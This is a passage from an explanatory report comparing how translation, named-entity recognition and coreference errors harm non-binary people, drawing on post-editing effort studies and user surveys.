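### How often do people meet each task?

Of the three tasks, translation is the one that most people use knowingly. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month and translate about a trillion words. Dev and colleagues also mention translation's wider use alongside its high ratings.

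There is no similar count for NER or coreference, which mostly run inside other products and can affect people who use no software themselves. A non-binary person who lives and works only in English might rarely use a translation app but send dozens of CVs through parsers. For a non-binary asylum seeker, translation probably matters far more. Google's figures therefore show that translation has the most users, but not that it processes the most text about non-binary people.

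### Who can see the mistake, and who can correct it?

Suppose River Hale, the invented nurse, applies for a job in Lyon. If River translates their own CV and can read some French, they may notice *infirmière* and change it. If the hospital translates the CV, River never sees the French version. And if the hospital's CV parser misses the name and drops the application, River may never hear back.

Translation errors are the easiest of the three to notice, but only for someone who knows both languages. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary users often know little or nothing of one of the languages. Fluent wording can also make a wrong translation seem reliable. Many users check a translation by having the software translate it back, but this doesn't reveal every gender error. If "I stayed" becomes the masculine *sono rimasto* in Italian,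 the reverse translation is "I stayed" again, so the speaker can't tell that the Italian refers to them as a man.

Translation can be as hidden as the other two tasks when it runs inside a larger system. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) warns that such covert translation makes it even harder for users to judge how reliable the result is.

Reading a wrong "he" about oneself hurts in a way that an unseen wrong link does not, so visible errors do more representational harm. But hidden errors are harder to contest, because someone who loses an interview to one doesn't know there is anything to appeal. In this respect, allocational harm from NER and coreference is the greater worry.

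Errors are also easier to correct in translation, as long as the user controls the text. People can edit a translated CV before they send it, but an applicant can't edit the output of an employer's parser. Nor can a patient take back a name that a masking tool left readable in a document others have already received. Developers can retrain those systems, but this helps only future cases.

### What it costs to correct a translation

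Even errors that can be corrected take effort to correct. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this effort with 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students. The participants corrected Google Translate's output for English sentences, most of them from Wikipedia biographies and the rest from TED talks. For each sentence, one participant made sure the translation referred to people in the feminine, and another did the same for the masculine. Any difference in effort therefore came from how the system had handled gender.

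The table shows the total time for each set of 250 sentences, in hours and minutes, and how many of the sentences needed any change.

| Target language and English text | Time: feminine | Time: masculine | Changed: feminine | Changed: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, talks, gender open | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
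| Spanish, biographies, gender open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, biographies, gender open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long. They also needed about 3.2 times as many edits (12.7 per 100 words, compared with 4.0 for the masculine ones), although the paper's introduction gives the ratio as four. The gap was smallest when the English stated the person's gender. When it didn't, Google Translate mostly chose the masculine, so the masculine version needed little correction.

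Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a customer would pay a translator for this work. If the price depended on the amount of editing, the Italian texts would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine, a difference of 14%. This difference is sensitive to small changes in the amount of editing because the price rises in steps. The higher rate starts at 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine texts only just exceeded that, with 10.9. Under a fixed price per word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator is not paid for the extra editing.

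The study gives another reason to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of harm. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the gender gap in a standard automatic score with the gap in human effort. The correlation was only −0.19 for the number of edits and −0.18 for time, where −1 would mean that the gap in scores predicts the gap in effort perfectly.

The participants knew which gender to use and were looking for mistakes. People translating their own documents might miss some. They would then spend less time on corrections but send out a text that misgenders them.

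Savoldi and colleagues tested only feminine and masculine forms. They left out neutral and newer forms because participants would have differed in how well they knew them, which would have added effort unrelated to the system's bias. The study therefore provides solid evidence of harm to women, and to anyone else who needs feminine forms, but it doesn't measure harm to non-binary people.

*Gender-Fair Post-Editing* (Lardelli and Gromann, 2023) comes closer to that. Six professional translators corrected DeepL's German versions of three news texts, each about 150 words long, on non-binary actors in television series. They used a different approach for each text. Neutral rewording took 20 minutes on average, forms with a character such as the gender star took 18, and a system of new endings took 24. These differences were not statistically significant.

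These times work out at 7 to 9 seconds per English word. In the study by Savoldi and colleagues, professionals needed about 1.9 seconds per word to make the German biographies feminine and 0.4 to make them masculine. This suggests that correcting a text about a non-binary person takes several times as long as either, but the comparison is rough because the texts and instructions differed and Lardelli and Gromann's translators had to look up forms they had never used at work. One translator concentrated so hard on the new endings that they had little attention left for the rest of the translation. A non-binary person who uses such forms every day might be much faster, but none of the six translators was non-binary.

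Both studies show that translation errors are harmful, but neither covers NER or coreference, so they don't show that these errors are more harmful than a missed name or a wrong coreference link.

### What later surveys asked

No later survey appears to have had affected people compare the three tasks. In a 2023 survey, Lauscher and colleagues asked people how translation systems should treat pronouns, which measures preferences rather than the severity of harms. For *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023), Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues brought queer and non-binary people together with translators and technical experts to work on the design of translation systems, but did not have them rate harms.

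Other surveys concern different technology. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) asked 35 people, most of them non-binary, about AI image generators. Its sample was larger than Dev and colleagues' but hardly more varied, since 30 participants were white and all had some familiarity with AI. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants criticised ChatGPT's answers to prompts about non-binary people as condescending and stereotypical. A chatbot can write such an answer while getting every name and pronoun right, so none of the three tasks covers this harm.

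The most recent of these studies, *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), found that 33% of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 73% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. It does not trace the difference to errors with names or pronouns. The 2021 comparison would also be difficult to repeat with chatbots, because someone who gets a wrong pronoun can rate how harmful it is but usually can't tell which of the three tasks went wrong.
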